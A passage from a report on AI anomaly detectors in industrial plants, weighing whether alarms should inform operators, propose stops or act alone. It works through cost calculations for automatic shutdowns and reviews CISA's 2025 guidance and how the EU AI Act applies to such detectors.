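Even with these defences, a detector can be wrong, so an owner has to decide what an alarm may trigger. The detector can inform an operator, who decides what to do. It can propose an action, such as stopping a pump, and wait for the operator's approval. Or it can act alone, by sending a command to a PLC or shutting the plant down. The consequences of an error depend on which of these roles the detector has.

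| Role | False alarm | Missed attack | Alarm that an attacker provokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Time spent checking, and less attention for the next alarm | The attack continues until a person or a safety device stops it | Staff look in the wrong place |
| Proposes | The same, plus a needless stop if the operator approves it | The same, and staff may find the lack of a proposal reassuring | A needless stop if the attacker deceives the operator too |
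| Acts alone | A needless stop every time | The same, with fewer people watching if staff have come to rely on the detector | The attacker can stop the plant at will |

In the earlier example, the WADI detector would raise about ten false alarms a week. If an operator needs 20 minutes to check each one, checking them all takes a little over three hours. If each false alarm stopped the plant, the staff would probably disconnect the detector within days.

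A missed attack does much the same harm whichever of the three roles the detector has, because a detector that raises no alarm has nothing to propose or act on. Giving it more authority only changes what happens after it raises an alarm.

Letting a detector act matters most when an attacker deliberately triggers a false alarm. This takes much less skill than hiding an attack, since almost any implausible reading will do. If the detector only advises, the false alarm wastes the operators' time, but if it can stop the plant, the attacker can cause a shutdown by falsifying a few readings, without sending a command to any valve or pump.

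### When does an automatic stop pay?

Let p be the probability of an attack given an alarm, L the loss that a stop would avert and C the cost of a needless stop. On average, stopping pays only if

p · L > (1 − p) · C

or, rearranged, if L/C is greater than (1 − p)/p. For the WADI detector, with one attack second in 10,000, p is about 0.7% (0.00675 before rounding) and (1 − p)/p is 147. If a needless stop costs €20,000, an automatic stop has to avert a loss of about €2.9 million to be worthwhile.

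That figure counts flagged seconds, but a plant stops once per alarm. With one real alarm a year and more than 500 false ones, as in the earlier calculation, the loss averted has to exceed €10 million. If attackers conceal the attack by falsifying four sensors, which cuts the detector's recall to 0.12, the ratio for flagged seconds worsens from 147 to 833.

The rule also overstates the benefit of automatic action, because an operator can usually still respond without it. If an operator could check the alarm and stop the plant ten minutes later, L should include only the damage done in those ten minutes. If an attacker is overfilling a tank that will take four hours to overflow, that damage is close to zero. If the attacker can burst a pipe within a minute, the damage is nearly the whole loss, but the detector has to raise the alarm within that minute to prevent it. A detector that averages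 its error over 60 seconds may be too slow. Automatic action is therefore most valuable against fast attacks, which also leave a detector the least time to gather evidence.

Some processes could release toxic gas or explode, and the loss could then realistically be thousands of times the cost of a stop. But such plants normally have a conventional safety system that shuts them down when a measurement reaches a fixed limit, so L should include only the harm that this system would fail to prevent.

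An owner can also choose a cheaper action than a full stop. Suppose the detector may only block remote setpoint changes for ten minutes, at a cost of €200. At a ratio of 147, it then has to avert a loss of about €29,000, which is much more plausible. But C can include more than lost production. The block could stop an engineer from responding remotely to a real emergency, and disconnecting a substation in a power grid cuts off customers.

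### A second, independent source

An owner can raise p by acting only when another source confirms the alarm. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the recall divided by the false-positive rate, which is 0.68/0.01, or 68. One alarm therefore raises the odds from 1:9,999 to 1:147. If a second source with the same recall and false-positive rate also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, the odds rise by another factor of 68, to 1:2.2. The probability of an attack is then 32%, and the loss averted has to be only 2.2 times the cost of a needless stop.

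This depends heavily on independence. The table shows what happens if some of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second source.

| False alarms that the second source repeats | Attack moments both flag | Normal seconds both flag per day | Probability of an attack | Loss averted must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second source | 68% (one detector) | 864 (one detector) | 0.7% | 147 × C |
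| Half | 46% | 432 | 0.9% | 108 × C |
| One in ten | 46% | 86 | 4.4% | 22 × C |
| One in 100 (independent) | 46% | 9 | 32% | 2.2 × C |

Two neural networks that read the same historian would probably share many false alarms, since a drifting sensor or an unusual start-up can disturb both. A better second source would be a level sensor on its own cable or a monitor that looks for unauthorised commands on the network. Even if the two detectors were fully independent, both would flag only 46% of attack moments, so requiring them to agree makes an alarm more likely to be real but misses more attacks.

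An attacker who controls both sources can undo the improvement by making both raise an alarm whether or not the plant is in danger. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of danger by 1 instead of 68.

If the plant stops only when both sources raise an alarm, an attacker can prevent the stop by silencing one. If either alarm is enough to stop the plant, the attacker has to silence both to prevent a stop, but can cause one by triggering whichever source is easier to reach. An owner could let either source alert an operator but require both to trigger an automatic action. An attacker would then have to silence both to avoid alerting the operator, and set off both to stop the plant.

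### A person as the second source

An operator who approves or rejects a proposed stop is a second source, and the same calculation applies. Suppose the operator approves 90% of the justified proposals and 5% of the unjustified ones. Approval then multiplies the odds by 18, and the required ratio falls from 147 to about 8. If the operator approves everything, the factor is 1, the ratio returns to 147, and the shutdown is effectively automatic even though a human nominally reviews it.

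Because fewer than one proposal in 100 is justified, an operator may also get into the habit of rejecting them all, including the justified ones.

The operator's check also has to be independent of the detector's data. Someone who checks a proposal on the SCADA screen may be looking at the same false readings that deceived the detector. CISA and its partner agencies suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against alternative sources, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. A technician who looks into the tank is very hard to deceive remotely, but getting there takes time, and in a water network the tank may be kilometres away.

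CISA also warns that staff who rely too much on an AI system may overlook a danger it has missed, and may lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand. A detector with few false alarms makes overreliance more likely because it gives people little reason to doubt it. An owner can measure the problem by occasionally inserting test proposals, some justified and some not, and counting how many the operators judge correctly. Approving a test proposal must not operate the real valves and pumps, in case an operator approves an unjustified one.

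### The guidance of December 2025

The most detailed official advice on these choices is voluntary guidance that CISA published in December 2025 with two other US bodies and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It covers AI in OT generally, not only intrusion detectors.

The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI when no human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them and AI may not meet a plant's strict timing requirements. Where an AI system does change the control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or other points where a person can intervene. They consider large language models almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions.

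Owners should also be able to bypass the AI system and return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies want them to set in advance the performance limits that trigger this change, and to include failures of the AI system in their emergency plans. The fallback has to work without the detector, and staff have to practise it to keep the skills it requires.

The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the OT network, with one-way transfer when the data go to business networks, so that the AI system has no permanent access to the plant. This largely limits a detector to advising. On the far side of a one-way link, it can inform operators and propose actions but cannot send commands. To let it act, the owner would have to open a path back into the plant, which an intruder or a dishonest supplier could also use.

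The agencies ask owners to demand a good deal from vendors:

- a description of the AI features in a product, a list of its software components and the place where its models run
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- a way to operate on site, without a constant connection to the vendor
- control over when AI features are switched on or off

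After installation, owners should log the system's inputs and outputs, watch for drift, and track alarm errors, which distract operators and can cause unnecessary downtime.

The guidance is much less specific about deception. The agencies tell owners to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models and to have specialists attack the system regularly. They do not specify which readings testers should be able to falsify, what testers should know about the detector, or what share of attacks the detector must still catch. An owner could follow this advice by using a single weak test of the kind that has made adversarial training look more effective than it is.

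They also give no limit for false alarms. Their worked example, a fictional system that predicts generator failures, has numerical targets for downtime, maintenance costs and network load, but requires only that false alarms be "rare" and give operators enough context to act. For an automatic shutdown, the difference between one false alarm a week and one a year would determine whether the system is worth having.

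### Does the EU AI Act cover these detectors?

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main technical duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the most relevant duties. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions and make it resilient against outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, they must take measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. They may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. Providers of systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A detector could create such a loop if it discarded whatever raised an alarm and trained on the rest.

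Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy and no test for resilience, but it calls for the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions and aim to inform the missing standards and benchmarks.

The duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling identical units. Systems intended for public authorities must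 comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Annex III covers AI in critical infrastructure only where it is a safety component. Recital 55 of the Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confirm this exclusion and limit the high-risk class to systems used by organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical. Under the guidelines, classification also depends partly on whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

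A traffic-based detector that only informs is fairly clearly outside the high-risk class, because the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes, for example, software that monitors a grid's network traffic and alerts security staff.

Process-based detectors are harder to classify. According to the same page, software that finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdown procedures is high-risk, but software that finds them for an operator to check is not. A detector that shows an operator an anomaly and proposes a shutdown fits both descriptions.

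A detector that acts alone seems the clearest case for the high-risk class, but the draft guidelines are ambiguous. They list an AI system that triggers a safe stop as an example of a safety function, yet they exclude components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. An intruder is presumably a third party, so a literal reading could exempt a detector that stops the plant only when it finds an attack. However, the July regulation defines a safety component to include one whose failure endangers people or property, and a detector that can wrongly shut down a water supply might meet that definition. The Commission published the draft in May, before this change, so the final version may settle the question.

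The cybersecurity exclusion also has limits. The Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft treats AI used for cybersecurity as potentially high-risk under the separate rules for products. A detector built into a regulated device could therefore face duties that would not apply to the same software on a plant's server.

Providers have some influence over whether a detector counts as high-risk, because that depends on the purpose they state for it. A vendor who sells a detector solely for cybersecurity can probably avoid the high-risk duties under Annex III. If the owner then connects its alarm to a shutdown, the detector takes on a safety role that the vendor may never have tested it for.

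Even a provider who accepts the duties can't yet look up how to meet them. Providers who follow the EU's harmonised standards may presume that they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. But according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by the time of the update, and the rest were still in development.
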